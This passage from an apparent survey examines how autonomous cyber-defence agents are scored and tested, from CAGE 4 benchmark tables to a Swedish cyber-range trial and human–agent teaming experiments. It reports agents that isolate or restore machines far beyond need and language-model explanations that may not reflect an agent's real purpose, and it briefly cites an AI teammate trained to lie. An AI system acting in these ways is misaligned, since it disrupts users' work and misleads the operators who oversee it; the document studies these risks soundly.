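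Even when precision is clearly defined, it doesn't measure how many restores an agent orders. An agent that restores one compromised host per episode and ignores the rest has a precision of 100%. An agent can also order too many restores. When Rice and colleagues removed the waiting time from their scripted supervisor, it ordered about 402 restores per episode, of which only about 74 ran. Its restores were 65.2% correct, compared with 45.6% for KEEP, but its score was −520, which was 333 points worse than KEEP's. When the researchers held its orders, the simulator carried out exactly the same actions, but the score rose to −193, about the same as KEEP's.

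### Reading a reported score

Rice and colleagues examined five published tables of CAGE 4 results and found that none included all the information needed to compare its numbers. Suppose the freight company sees defender A advertised at −140 and defender B at −165. It could take the following steps, in order, to check whether A is the better defender.

1. Ask how many times the developers trained each agent and what every copy scored. If each score comes from the best of several runs, or from a single run, the 25-point difference could easily be luck in training. The company should also ask for the exact copy that produced the score, since a retrained one may behave differently.

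2. Ask how the developers evaluated that copy: how many episodes, which seeds, and whether the agent picks actions at random. With KEEP's level of noise, the difference between two independent 100-episode scores has a standard error of about 9 points. A gap of 25 would then rarely be chance, but a gap of 5 often would. A "±" needs an explanation too, because some papers use it for the spread between whole evaluations, which may be 1 or 2 points, and others for the spread between episodes, which may be 60.

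3. Compare the agents against the same attackers, including some that neither met in training. If A leads against the standard attacker and B against three others, the company has little reason to prefer A.

4. Look for charges that the score hides. If A ordered 30 restores per episode and B ordered 70, their losses without the restore charge would be 110 and 95, and B would be ahead. The same arithmetic can expose a mismatch between tables. The paper on HC-MARL, another hierarchical team, reports about 230 restores per episode in one table and a score of −146 in another, although the restores alone should cost more than that. Either its score leaves out the charge or the scored runs restored far fewer hosts. The company should also ask whose software added up the points, because the official script accepts the total that an entrant's own software returns.

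5. Measure what happened on the network. Hicks and colleagues would record the number and kind of attacks on each host, along with where the defender acted and what it did there. For the freight company, the most useful figures would be the minutes that dispatch was down, whoever caused the outage, and the number of employees who lost their laptops when no attacker was present.

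## Testing on real machines and against human defenders

An agent can earn a high benchmark score and still fail on a real network. In a simulator, the designer decides how often alerts are wrong and whether commands fail. On real machines, logs arrive late, commands get lost and ordinary programs set off alarms. *FOE-Dreamer* (Du and Kiekintveld, 2026) cites one of the few measurements of the difference, in which policies trained in CybORG's simulator succeeded only 66% of the time on its matching emulated network.

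Much recent work still does not include that test. *Crossing the Cyber Divide* (2026) moves agents trained in Cyberwheel to two other simulators but leaves full results on emulated machines to future work. *ARENA* (2026) points out that developers validate language-model defenders in one environment and deploy them in another, assuming without testing that their abilities carry over.

### Stages between the simulator and the live network

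A team can bring an agent to a live network in four stages. Each stage gives more realistic evidence than the last, but mistakes do more harm.

| Stage | What the agent faces | What the stage can reveal | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulation | A few virtual machines running real software | Whether observations and commands work outside the simulator | How the agent copes with many hosts and ordinary work |
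| Cyber range | A whole virtual network with security tools, simulated users and staged attacks | The effects of false alarms, delays and failed commands, and how people do at the same task | How real users and unscripted attackers behave |
| Observation only | Alerts from the live network, with no power to act | How often the agent would interrupt real work | What its actions would have led to |
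| Limited action | The live network, with a few reversible actions | Side effects on real services | How the agent handles a major attack, unless one happens |

At the emulation stage, Hicks and colleagues would use real software to check what the agent observes, which actions are possible, how the network changes in response, and whether the reward still matches success. A mismatch in any of these can make the agent's training misleading, and it takes less work to find on five machines than on forty.

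### Trials on fewer than ten hosts

*A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, which describes a large Swedish trial, also reviews earlier work that trained and tested RL defenders on virtual machines. The networks in that work all had fewer than ten hosts. Iturbe and colleagues used four hosts and a digital measurement system, with no users apart from the attacker. Anh Tuan Le and colleagues used five hosts, and Hughes and colleagues used four. Most of these agents had a fixed place in their input for each machine, so adding a machine would have required retraining. Hughes and colleagues instead added up the alerts across the network, which hid where each alert came from.

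These trials showed that RL can work with real software. But they provide little evidence about false alarms, because an agent on a network of four machines with no users has few chances to disrupt legitimate work.

Du and Kiekintveld trained a defender directly on an emulated network of eight hosts, without a hand-built simulator. Every five seconds, the agent could isolate or reboot a host, record more detail, set a decoy or wait. It learned its own model of how the network behaved and did most of its practice inside that model. Training took three days on eight copies of the network. Each episode lasted about eight minutes, so the agent could complete at most about 4,100 real episodes.

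| Defender | Cautious attacker | Bold attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Agent with a learned model | −48 | −38 |
| Rainbow, a standard RL method without one | −102 | −76 |
| Expert-inspired rule | −138 | −88 |
| Doing nothing | −178 | −285 |

The cautious attacker leaves a host as soon as it suspects a decoy, while the bold one carries on. The learned model clearly helped against both. However, both attackers followed fixed scripts, and part of the training used a record of the attacker's actual actions, which would not be available on a live network. The result better supports training on a copy of a network than training on the network itself.

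### A two-hour attack on 37 machines

The Swedish trial, published in 2026, was larger than any comparable test its researchers could find. They built a network of 37 virtual machines, mostly running Windows, on Crate, the cyber range of the Swedish Defence Research Agency. The network represented a system for tracking maintenance, buying spare parts and recording costs and salaries. Simulated users exchanged emails, opened files and visited internal websites. A simulated administrator occasionally logged in to other machines and ran commands, activity that can look much like an intrusion.

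The attacker was Lore, a program that chooses and carries out attacks automatically. In its "Guided" mode, it took the fastest path to the payroll server and ignored other machines. In its "Exploratory" mode, it chose targets more randomly and could use more techniques. Lore always started on a log server that the defenders could neither see nor control, so they could never remove it completely. Each attack lasted two hours, roughly the time Lore needed to reach its goals when nobody resisted.

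The defenders had two actions: switching off a host, or blocking traffic between a host and the other sections of the network. The researchers tested four automated defenders:

- one that did nothing;
- a simple rule that applied a defence wherever it saw a sign of attack;
- an RL agent trained on perfect alerts;
- an RL agent trained with 1% false alarms and 1% missed attacks.

Both RL agents trained only in simulation, for two million steps, with varying networks, attackers and entry points. The trial had 134 episodes, about 30 for each automated defender. Before each episode, the researchers restored the network from a saved copy and let it settle for half an hour. They randomly chose the attacker's mode, whether users were present and which of three less important machines to remove.

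### Describing the network as a list of facts

To avoid retraining when hosts change, the researchers described the network in a *relational* database, which lists things and the connections between them. For a file server, the database might record that it is a host, that its availability is rated 4, that it connects to a certain section of the network, and that someone has tried to exploit a flaw in it. Adding a laptop only adds more facts of the same kinds.

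A graph neural network, like the one in King and colleagues' agent, takes these facts as input and assigns a probability to each possible action on each item. The input identifies items by type, not name, so the agent can't tell two laptops apart until an alert concerns one of them or something connected to it. The neural network's size depends on the number of types, not the number of hosts, so only a new type of item or action would require retraining.

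Removing three machines had no significant effect on any defender's results, but this was a mild test because none of them was among the narrow attacker's targets. The stronger evidence is that the RL agents could operate on the range at all after training only on simulated networks.

### Turning alerts into attack steps

In the simulator, the agent learns directly that a certain attack step has happened. On the range, it had only the alerts from Wazuh, a security monitoring program that used its standard rules and 586 more from a public collection. The researchers had to translate between these alerts and the simulator's observations.

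The researchers ran Lore and the simulated users for a week and assigned the resulting alerts by hand to 11 kinds of attack step. An alert could count only if it identified an item in the database, for example by an address or username. For some steps, the assignment also depended on details such as whether a connection was between two sections of the network or within one.

The researchers wanted to catch as many attacks as possible, so they assigned most alerts to an attack step even if ordinary activity could have caused them. They then ran the network without an attacker to measure false alarms. On average, each attack step appeared falsely in 1.7% of time steps without users and 3.3% with them. The defenders checked for alerts every 30 seconds, or 240 times in a two-hour episode, so the higher rate means an average of about eight false alarms per attack step in each episode.

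The translation also relied on alerts from the same attack program the researchers used in the trial, so it might miss more with a different attacker.

### What each choice cost

The score combines the harm done by the attacker with the disruption caused by the defender. At each time step, the cost is:

cost = Σ (C + I) + Σ D

The first sum covers every host the attacker has gained full control of, where C and I are the host's ratings for confidentiality and integrity. The second covers every defence in force. D is the host's availability rating if the defender has switched it off, and half that rating if the defender has blocked its traffic. The ratings run from 1 to 5 and came from an outside party that had helped design the network's functions. The final score is the negative of the total cost, so scores closer to 0 are better.

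The payroll server has ratings of 2 for confidentiality, 5 for integrity and 5 for availability. The defender loses 7 points per step if the attacker takes the server, 5 for switching it off, and 2.5 for blocking its traffic. Switching it off is therefore worthwhile only if the attacker would otherwise have more than a 5 in 7 chance (71%) of taking it. The threshold for blocking its traffic is 36%. This calculation leaves out any harm the attacker could do to other machines from the server.

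The office computers have the same ratings as the payroll server, so a defender that switches one off over a false alarm loses as many points as it would for switching off the server. Over a full episode, the loss is 5 × 240 = 1,200 points.

### Results with users present

| Defender | Wide attacker: total | Harm from attack | Cost of defence | Narrow attacker: total | Harm from attack | Cost of defence |
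|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | −2,875 | −1,806 | −1,069 | −2,956 | −2,141 | −815 |
| RL, trained with false alarms | −8,597 | −3,032 | −5,565 | −5,812 | −1,655 | −4,157 |
| Doing nothing | −10,875 | −10,875 | 0 | −2,883 | −2,883 | 0 |
| Simple rule | −12,157 | −2,050 | −10,107 | −9,525 | −1,479 | −8,046 |
| RL, trained on perfect alerts | −14,270 | −1,815 | −12,456 | −13,205 | −1,435 | −11,770 |

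Against the narrow attacker, doing nothing worked better than any automated defender. That attacker took over few valuable machines, and the total harm it did was about equal to keeping 2.4 office computers switched off for two hours. A defender could improve on doing nothing only by acting rarely and on the right machines. All three active defenders reduced the harm from the attack, but the disruption they caused outweighed the harm they prevented.

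This result depends on how much an attack matters compared with downtime. Against the narrow attacker, the RL agent trained with false alarms prevented 1,228 points of harm but caused 4,157 points of disruption. Harm would have to count about 3.4 times as much for the agent to break even with doing nothing. Against the wide attacker, the agent would still break even if harm counted 29% less. These figures come from the averages in the table. The paper also tests different weights, but its text and formula define the weighting parameter in opposite ways.

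Against the wide attacker, the agent averaged about 2,300 points better than doing nothing, but its scores had a standard deviation of 4,745, partly because it sometimes let the attacker into the office computers. If its 30 or so episodes were divided evenly among the four combinations of attacker and users, each average comes from only seven or eight episodes, and the lead could be due to chance.

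The RL agent trained with false alarms beat the simple rule in all four combinations, while the one trained on perfect alerts lost to it in all four. The claim in the paper's abstract that the RL agents were more efficient overall than the rule is therefore true only of the agent trained with false alarms.

### False alarms made the difference

The agent trained on perfect alerts had seen no false alarms in training. It reacted to signs of attack both on a machine and on the machines connected to it, which the simple rule did not use. As a result, it had the lowest harm from attacks of any automated defender and the highest cost of defence. It chose to wait in 85% of its decisions, compared with 88% for the rule and 94% for the agent trained with false alarms.

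The scores without simulated users show how much ordinary work added to the problem.

| Defender | Wide attacker, no users | Narrow attacker, no users |
|---|---|---|
| RL, trained with false alarms | −7,779 | −3,214 |
| Doing nothing | −11,020 | −2,904 |
| Simple rule | −11,586 | −4,721 |
| RL, trained on perfect alerts | −12,422 | −6,307 |

Against the narrow attacker, adding users increased the total cost by about 80% for the agent trained with false alarms and roughly doubled it for the other two active defenders. Most of the increase came from needless defences. The harm from the attack also grew for the rule and for the agent trained on perfect alerts. Defenders could take only one action every 30 seconds, so these two may have lost time dealing with false alarms while the attacker moved on.

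Users made much less difference against the wide attacker, raising costs by 5% to 14%. In that mode, Lore kept scanning office computers that it could not capture, so the defenders received misleading alerts even when there were no users.

Training with false alarms helped a great deal, even though the false alarm rate was 1% in training and 3.3% on the range with users. Training at 3.3% is an obvious next step, but it might make the agent slower to respond to real attacks.

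Nyberg, Berglund and colleagues (2026) had found a similar pattern in simulation in a companion paper, *The MAL Simulator*. The simple rule did best when alerts were perfect, and an RL agent trained with false alarms did best when they were not. The simulator was therefore useful for choosing between agents. The defenders did much worse in simulation when the attacker was also an RL agent. The range trial included no such attacker, and a skilled opponent might lower their scores there too.

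### What five people can show

Five people with experience in log analysis did the same two-hour task with simulated users present. Two faced the wide attacker and three faced the narrow one. They used Wazuh's dashboard and a simple web form with the same two actions the agents had.

| Participant | Attacker | Harm from attack | Cost of defence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Narrow | −1,568 | −804 | −2,372 |
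| B | Narrow | −2,462 | −1,035 | −3,497 |
| C | Narrow | −2,393 | −606 | −2,999 |
| D | Wide | −2,058 | −1,075 | −3,133 |
| E | Wide | −1,554 | −1,063 | −2,617 |

Against the wide attacker, people limited the harm about as well as the RL agent trained on perfect alerts, at less than a tenth of its cost of defence. They were much better at telling which alerts to ignore. Against the narrow attacker, they allowed more harm than any of the active automated defenders did, but still had far better total scores because they disrupted so little.

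The five participants' results show that much better scores are possible on this task than the agents achieved, but five people are too few to estimate how well operators do in general. For the three who faced the narrow attacker, a 95% interval for the average runs from about −4,360 to −1,560. The best RL agent's score of −5,812 is well outside that range, but the score for doing nothing, −2,883, is inside it. Only participant A did better than doing nothing. For the two who faced the wide attacker, the interval runs from about −6,150 to above 0, the best possible score. The people's lead over the best agent is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

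The participants may also have had better information, because they could read alerts on the dashboard while the agents received only the translated attack steps. Part of the difference may therefore come from details lost when the alerts were translated, rather than from human judgement.

The participants also knew they had a task to do and concentrated on one network for two hours. An operator on a night shift has other work, and some networks have no operator at all. On an unattended network, the agent should be compared with doing nothing. By that comparison, the best agent was probably useful against the wide attacker and clearly harmful against the narrow one, and the network's owner would not know in advance which to expect.

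### Failures in the test itself

The researchers also list problems they encountered, several of which would never occur in a typical simulator. Their first version of the blocking command also stopped the host from sending alerts, so the agent could no longer monitor any machine it blocked. They had planned to let defenders delete user accounts, but Lore usually captured the main administrator account, and deleting that broke the machine. Some commands never ran because a queue was full, but the agent's database recorded them as successful. The simulated users could originally switch machines back on, which repeatedly undid the agent's defences.

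In several runs, Lore was not working properly, but the researchers thought the defenders were stopping it. They discovered the fault only when they added the defender that does nothing. After that, they began each day with an undefended attack to confirm that Lore could still succeed.

Two mistakes remained throughout the trial. The log server where the attacker started lacked the monitoring software the researchers had meant to install, so a defender could not shut the attacker out completely, as it could in the simulator. Another error hid every attempt to connect to other sections of the network, an attack step the agents had trained with. These mistakes made the task harder than the one the agents had practised and may have lowered their scores, but a live network could easily have the same faults.

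### ARCD's move from PrimAITE to PalisAIDE

The British ARCD programme also moved agents out of simulation. Frazer-Nash reports that agents trained in the PrimAITE simulator first ran in an emulated environment called Imaginary Yak. A later project prepared agents for PalisAIDE, a virtual cyber range on Microsoft's Azure cloud that models a military network. Unlike ARCD's ship and aircraft projects, PalisAIDE is not a hardware test.

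QinetiQ evaluated the agents independently of the companies that trained them. According to QinetiQ's *Rising cyber threats and workforce gaps*, published in April 2025, its evaluators tested the agents in PrimAITE and then put the best one into PalisAIDE. Both environments had two types of attacker, a range of users and four mission objectives. The evaluators measured how far users could complete their missions in normal conditions, under attack, and after the agent had tried to recover the network. They also ran the agent without an attacker to see whether it harmed the missions by itself.

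This is more meaningful than the Swedish cost formula because it measures whether people can do their work instead of adding up ratings for machines. The evaluation found mismatches between the configurations of the two environments and suggested that more varied training would make the agents more robust. But QinetiQ gives no scores, so it is unknown how much performance dropped between PrimAITE and PalisAIDE.

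Another ARCD team built a matching simulator and emulator called CAESAR, in which agents use the same commercial security tools as human defenders and attackers. Miles (2024) reported in *AI vs. AI* that the team had recently made its first successful transfer between the two, and that training this way was more than 1,000 times faster than training on a real system. Frazer-Nash later said that the consultancy Accenture would have human attackers test the team's agent, the first such exercise in the programme. Human attackers can adapt to an agent's responses, which Lore's two modes did not test.

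### Watching a live network, then acting on it

A team can feed a live network's alerts to an agent and record its decisions without carrying them out. Boboila and colleagues evaluated language models this way on a test network, so the models' wrong choices did no damage.

Suppose the freight company runs its agent this way for four weeks. The agent proposes 60 isolations, and operators find a real problem behind only three of them. If each of the other 57 would have stopped one person's work for 20 minutes, the company would have lost 19 hours of work by carrying them out. The managers can compare that figure with the likely cost of an intrusion, and the engineers can use the 57 cases to improve the simulator's users and alerts.

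A company that only observes the agent's proposals cannot tell whether they would have worked. If the agent proposes isolating a laptop and nobody does so, the laptop stays connected and keeps producing alerts. The agent's next proposal then responds to a situation that its first might have prevented. A month with no detected attacks is also weak evidence that the agent missed none, so the company could hire testers to stage a few harmless ones.

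Once the company is satisfied with the proposals, it can let the agent carry out one or two of them, such as blocking an outside address for an hour. ARCD's aircraft project planned to restrict its agent similarly, with "Rules of Engagement" that limit which actions it selects. Given the Swedish mishaps, the engineers should start by confirming on the host or firewall that each command took effect, checking that an isolated laptop can still send alerts, and seeing whether users find ways to reconnect it.

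## Putting the agent beside human operators

Once an agent may act on a live network, it shares the work with the people who already defend it. An agent that defends well by itself will not necessarily help them. It may interrupt an operator at a bad moment, or isolate the machine that the operator is investigating. Showing that the two belong together takes three scores: one for people alone, one for the agent alone and one for the team. The benefit of teamwork is then:

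gain = S(team) − max(S(people), S(agent))

S is a score where higher is better. Suppose operators alone keep 80% of services running during an attack, the agent alone keeps 60%, and the team keeps 75%. The team scores 15 points higher than the agent alone, but the gain is −5 points because the operators would have done better without the agent.

In an experiment outside security, *Who/What is My Teammate?* (2021) found that mixed teams of people and AI outperformed all-human teams, but all-AI teams did best. Members of the mixed teams also rated their shared understanding of the task 58% lower than members of all-human teams did. The Swedish range trial scored people and agents separately and had no mixed team.

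There is some reason to expect that adding an agent to a human team will improve security. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) compared language-model agents with human teams on the same new set of challenges. The best agent scored 4,900 points, enough for second place among the top ten human teams, and cost $96.32 in model fees. People and agents found different challenges difficult, so a mixed team could in principle solve more than either alone. The study recommends letting the agent work alone most of the time, with people occasionally steering it and checking its results. But competitors, unlike network defenders, do not have to keep a company's services running, and a mixed team benefits from its members' different strengths only if it can tell whose judgement to follow.

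### Six teams at a NATO exercise

*Evaluation of an Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent at NATO Cyber Coalition Exercise* (Blakely, Billings et al., 2023) describes a direct test with human teams in Tallinn in 2022. Each of the six teams had a list of objectives, which included stopping the other teams from achieving theirs, and monitored a simulated small power grid that supported its network. Three teams, chosen at random, received a prototype of AICA, the agent NATO researchers had designed for military platforms. The measures were total system uptime and the teams' own reports.

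The trial mainly produced a list of things to improve, including the prototype's automated responses and how it interacted with operators. The abstract includes no claim that teams with the agent kept their systems running longer.

Random assignment was a strength, since otherwise the most capable teams might have ended up with the agent. But with only six teams, the result could have been persuasive only if the three teams with the agent had the three highest uptimes. If the agent made no difference, that would still happen 5% of the time, since there are 20 ways to choose three teams out of six. If the teams with the agent came first, second and fourth, the chance of a result at least that good would rise to 10%. The teams were also obstructing one another, so each team's uptime depended partly on its opponents. And they knew whether they had the agent, which may have influenced their reports.

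### People and simulated people in the same game

Carnegie Mellon University's Dynamic Decision Making Laboratory (DDMLab) started with human defenders working alone. In its Interactive Defense Game, a person uses a web browser to take the blue agent's place in a small CybORG scenario with four computers and three servers. The player sees the last activity detected on each machine and how far the attacker has got, then chooses to monitor the network or to analyse, clean or restore a host.

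For *Learning About Simulated Adversaries from Human Defenders using Interactive Cyber-Defense Games*, Prebot, Du and Gonzalez (2023) recruited 120 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They randomly assigned each person to face either B-line or Meander, the two scripted attackers from CAGE 2, for seven episodes of 25 steps.

| Average per episode | Against B-line | Against Meander |
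|---|---|---|
| Points lost | 56.1 | 34.8 |
| Points a passive defender would lose | 160 | 100 |
| Disruptions of the operational server | 0.94 | 0.49 |
| Steps taken to recover the server | 2.75 | 1.31 |

Against either attacker, people lost about 35% as many points as a passive defender would have. They improved with practice only against B-line, probably because its direct route is easier to predict. They had fewer disruptions in later episodes but did not reliably recover from them faster, so they had learned to stop the attacker earlier. Players who took more preventive actions lost far fewer points.

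Only 12 of the 120 people had a relevant master's degree and more than five years' experience in network operations and security. People with a stronger security background lost slightly more points, perhaps because they spent more turns analysing hosts. Such analysis may waste turns in a game with no ordinary users to cause false alarms, but it may be sensible on a real network, so the game is a doubtful guide to how professionals would perform.

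Du, Prebot and Gonzalez (2024), in *Turing-like Experiment in a Cyber Defense Game*, compared these players with a cognitive model, a program designed to make decisions as people do. The model stores each experience as a situation, an action and a result. In a new situation, it retrieves similar experiences and averages their results for each possible action, giving more weight to those it is more likely to retrieve. For example, an action with a 75% chance of retrieving a loss of 1 point and a 25% chance of retrieving a loss of 11 gets a value of −3.5. The model chooses the action with the highest value.

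The researchers ran 40 of these simulated defenders for 2,000 episodes in each of several conditions. Like the people, the models started badly against B-line and then improved more against it than against Meander. The people learned more efficiently, since they had only seven episodes. The models resembled the people in their average learning curves, but Du and colleagues left predicting individual decisions to later work. A model that could predict those decisions might help an agent anticipate its human partner. If the model itself were the partner, though, it might share the person's weaknesses and therefore add little.

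DDMLab has since moved on to mixed teams. Its *Year in Review 2024* (2025) lists an experiment by Du, Prébot and colleagues that evaluates cognitive agents as collaborators in "human-autonomy cyber defense teams". Comparing agents as partners can show which one people work with best, but measuring a gain from teamwork also requires people and agents to do the same task separately.

### Forecasts for 40 of 80 defenders

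An agent could also give operators information and leave the action to them. Aref, Wei and Mandayam (2026) tested this in *Bounded Reasoning* with 80 Mechanical Turk workers from software and IT services. Each played 40 rounds on a map of six vulnerable points in a cloud system, choosing one point to defend each round while an RL attacker chose one to attack. The attacker succeeded if the two choices differed.

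Everyone saw the possible payoffs and, after each round, what the attacker had done. Half also saw probabilities on the links between the points, calculated from the attacker's policy and each exploit's chance of success. The display did not recommend an action.

| Share of data protected | With forecasts | Without | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 rounds | 0.859 | 0.853 | 0.006 (−0.006 to 0.019) |
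| Rounds 21–30 | – | – | 0.018 (−0.005 to 0.041) |
| Rounds 31–40 | – | – | 0.015 (−0.014 to 0.044) |

None of these differences is statistically reliable. The score also has a narrow range, because the attacker can take at most one point per round. If both sides chose at random, the attacker would take any given point with probability 1/6 × 5/6, so the expected score would be 1 − 5/36, or 0.861, however the data were distributed. The players did not choose at random, and neither did the attacker in most later rounds, but because random play scores so high, the measure can miss a real difference in skill.

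With 40 people in each group, the experiment was likely to detect an effect only if it was fairly large, about 0.63 standard deviations or more. The workers also chose which version to play by accepting one of two job listings, so the groups may have differed from the start. The result is therefore weak evidence that forecasts are useless, but it does not support the assumption that more information from an algorithm improves defence.

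People with forecasts finished in 378 seconds on average, compared with 460 for people without them. They may have used the numbers to narrow their attention, or they may have followed them without much thought. Aref and colleagues point out that occasional wrong forecasts would show which, since people who simply follow the numbers would defend worse.

The clearest finding was that players were more likely to choose the same point again after a successful defence than after a failed one. After a success, they repeated their choice 36% of the time with forecasts and 27% without, but after a failure these rates fell to 13% and 8%, below the 17% expected by chance. The automated defenders showed no such pattern. An attacker who noticed this habit could strike the same place twice, and an agent that knew about it could cover the point its partner had just abandoned.

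### What an operator needs to see

An operator with two minutes to veto an isolation needs to know what the agent has detected, what it has just done and why it proposes this step. The agent should provide this information without being asked, as members of effective teams often do. *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, a review of research on mixed teams, describes a simulated drone mission in which teams with an artificial member performed as well as novice human teams but tended to volunteer less information.

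CybORGView, the inspection tool by Tholl and colleagues, draws two diagrams of the network for any step of a training run, one showing each host as the agent perceives it and the other showing its true state. A developer can immediately find a host that the agent treats as clean although the attacker controls it. Nobody has the true diagram on a live network, so an operator's version would have to show the agent's view next to the original alerts and any checks people have made. The operator might then notice, for example, that the agent has no record of tonight's maintenance.

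**Recent actions.** CybORGView also charts the order and frequency of the agent's actions, which shows when a policy has collapsed into repeating one action. It works only after training has finished, and its developers did not test it with operators. A live display would also have to distinguish orders from completed actions, since the CAGE 4 simulator silently discards some orders and commands failed unnoticed on the Swedish range. The agent also benefits from knowing whether an action succeeded. In *Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning*, Foley, Wang and colleagues (2022) added one bit to a CAGE 2 agent's observation showing whether its last action had succeeded. Its best score against B-line was −12.2, compared with −13.5 for an earlier agent of similar design.

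The most dependable explanation is a rule that people can read. Foley and colleagues wrote one for recognising the CAGE 2 attackers, which identifies the attacker as Meander if it scans two different hosts within the first four steps. An operator can check that rule against the log and see how it would fail if Meander paused between scans.

A neural network provides no such rule, so developers have to analyse it after training. In a *feature ablation*, they remove one input and measure how far the agent's score falls. Foley and colleagues used this method to find which parts of the observation matter most. Other methods, such as the widely used LIME, explain a single decision. LIME makes small changes to the inputs, records how the output changes, and fits a simple model to the results. Tholl and colleagues note that such methods usually require considerable technical knowledge.

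A language model can describe the same decision in words, but when it explains a separate RL agent, it infers the agent's reason from the outside. Tholl and colleagues warn that such an explanation is an interpretation, not evidence of what happened.

| Display | What it can tell the operator | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Network view and action history | The agent thinks laptop 7 is compromised and has isolated two others | It shows what the agent did, but not why |
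| Feature importance | The exploit alert on laptop 7 affected the choice most | An influential alert can still be false |
| Language-model explanation | The agent isolated laptop 7 to protect the dispatch server | The agent may have no such purpose, however plausible it sounds |

The numbers an agent shows to operators need similar care. A PPO agent might give isolating a laptop a probability of 90%, meaning only that the policy has a 90% chance of choosing that action. An operator could easily misread this as a 90% chance that the laptop is compromised. Even a real confidence estimate can do harm. Aref and colleagues cite one experiment in which a confidence display helped people when the AI's confidence matched its accuracy and hurt them when it did not. In another experiment they cite, explanations made people more willing to accept an AI's answers without improving the team's accuracy.

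The best notice for the freight company may be short. It could name the laptop, list the two alerts behind the proposal with their times, show how many seconds are left to veto the isolation, and give the steps to undo it. Operators could click a button to see a generated explanation, clearly labelled as a guess.

### Over-reliance, workload and skill

There is little evidence from working security operations centres. *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences* describes how analysts decide from moment to moment whether to rely on AI, depending on urgency and the likely consequences of a mistake. It also notes that few studies of trust are grounded in security operations.

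Pekaric, Zech and Mattson (2025), in *LLMs in Cybersecurity*, compared two exploratory focus groups making security decisions, one with a language model and one without. They warn that a model can improve accuracy but also encourage people to over-rely on it, reason less for themselves and all reach the same conclusions. Two groups are too few to measure how often this happens, but similar conclusions would be a particular problem for an operations centre, where a second analyst is a useful check only if the two do not repeat the same mistake. An attacker might also take control of the agent. Aref and colleagues cite an experiment in which an AI teammate trained to lie lowered its team's score over successive rounds.

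The case for using agents to reduce the workload is stronger. Mohsin and colleagues cite a study in which operations centres received 4,484 alerts a day and analysts ignored 67% of them. The remaining 1,480 amount to about one a minute, day and night. An agent that correctly closes harmless alerts would save analysts a lot of effort, but one that asks for approval each time would add to their queue.

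*Human-AI Collaboration in Real-World Complex Environment with Reinforcement Learning*, a 2023 study of simulated drones protecting an airport, found that people had a lower mental workload when correcting a trained agent than when controlling untrained drones. The two conditions differed in both the person's role and the agent's ability, so the result suggests that supervising a competent agent can be easier than manual control, but it may not apply to supervising a poor one.

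Workload also affects whether an operator can veto an action in time. Suppose the freight company's agent acts two minutes after each announcement unless someone stops it, and the operator needs 90 seconds to check a proposal. If another proposal arrives within the first minute of that check, the agent will carry out the second proposal before the operator has finished checking it. If proposals arrive at random, this would happen during about 15% of checks at ten proposals an hour and 39% at thirty. The operator would be most likely to miss a proposal during an attack, when proposals tend to arrive together.

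When something goes wrong, the operator has to work out which decision caused it. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human–AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, studied this problem in a game with several AI agents and delayed results. As their title indicates, people were biased in attributing errors. An operator supervising five blue agents could likewise restrict the wrong one after a breach that began an hour earlier. A shared timeline of actions and their confirmed effects would make that mistake less likely.

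Loss of skill is harder to assess, because it would take months to appear. *Navigating Autonomy* (Roch, Sievers and colleagues, 2024) describes the hope that AI tools will let experts concentrate on distinctly human skills. But new operators learn from the easier incidents. Players in the Carnegie Mellon game improved against B-line by facing it repeatedly, and an agent that contains every simple attack would take away that practice. No experiment described here measured whether operators lose skill, so the risk is plausible but undemonstrated. A company can guard against it fairly cheaply by running regular drills with the agent switched off. The drills should use varied attackers, because practice against a single predictable attacker mainly teaches people to beat that attacker.

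### A trial of the "alongside" claim

A proper test could use a cyber range like the Swedish one, professional operators and an agent that had already done reasonably well by itself. It would compare four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Why the trial needs it |
|---|---|
| Operators alone, with the same alert displays | Shows what people achieve without the agent's decisions |
| Agent alone | Shows whether the people add anything |
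| Agent acts after approval | Tests teamwork when people make every final decision |
| Agent acts unless vetoed | Tests teamwork when the agent is faster but people may be late |

Each operator would work under all three arrangements that involve people, against different attacks of similar difficulty. The order would vary between operators because people improve with practice. *Teammates Instead of Tools* used this kind of design for a target-identification task, in which every participant worked without help, with advice, with a power of consent and with a veto. It measured performance, trust, stress and workload.

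Comparing each operator's scores under different arrangements also reduces the number of operators needed. Aref and colleagues calculate that separate groups would need about 175 professionals each to detect a small effect of 0.3 standard deviations. For a medium effect of 0.5, separate groups need about 64 each. If each person's scores are moderately correlated (0.5), about 34 operators in all would be enough to detect the same medium effect. At three two-hour sessions each, that is 102 sessions and 204 hours of defence, plus training. The Swedish trial ran 134 episodes, so the range time is feasible, but finding 34 professionals who can each spare two days may be harder.

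An experiment that pairs an agent with human operators should mainly measure how much work the network's simulated users complete, and separately measure what the attacker steals or damages. The researchers should choose both measures before they see any results. The team would show a real gain only if it beat both the operators alone and the agent alone. Some attackers should be unfamiliar to the agent, and at least a few should be human testers who can change tactics. The operators should also have routine work on a second network, because a person who watches one agent for two hours will catch mistakes that a busy night shift would miss.

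The trial also has to include cases where the agent is wrong. The researchers could plant ten bad proposals, such as isolating a server during approved maintenance, among twenty good ones. An operator who accepts 19 of the good proposals and eight of the bad ones is relying on the agent too much. One who accepts 12 good ones and a single bad one is relying on it too little. The researchers should count accepted good and bad proposals separately, because an overall acceptance rate would not distinguish them. The time from each bad proposal to its veto would show how often operators step in too late.

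Measuring how working with the agent affects operators' own skill requires a follow-up of several months. Operators who had worked with the agent and a randomly chosen group who had not would then defend the range unaided. Detecting a medium effect would require about 64 people in each group, so several organisations would probably have to share the study.

Results from the four arrangements can also support different uses of the agent. If the team outperforms the agent alone but not the operators alone, the agent might still be worth using on unstaffed shifts, but the trial would give no reason to add it to staffed ones. If the agent alone outperforms the team, researchers should check which human decisions lowered the score before recommending that operators not intervene, since they may have been protecting something the score didn't measure.

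## Deciding whether to deploy

Even after a successful trial, the owner of a live network has to consider what happens if an attacker takes control of the agent, how well the agent will work as the network changes after training, and who will answer for any outage it causes.

### What already runs on live networks

Rice and colleagues note in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* that playbooks on live networks already isolate or rebuild machines without waiting for a person. As of November 2026, they knew of no defender in production whose response policy came from RL, though one could exist, since a vendor may not disclose how it trained a product.

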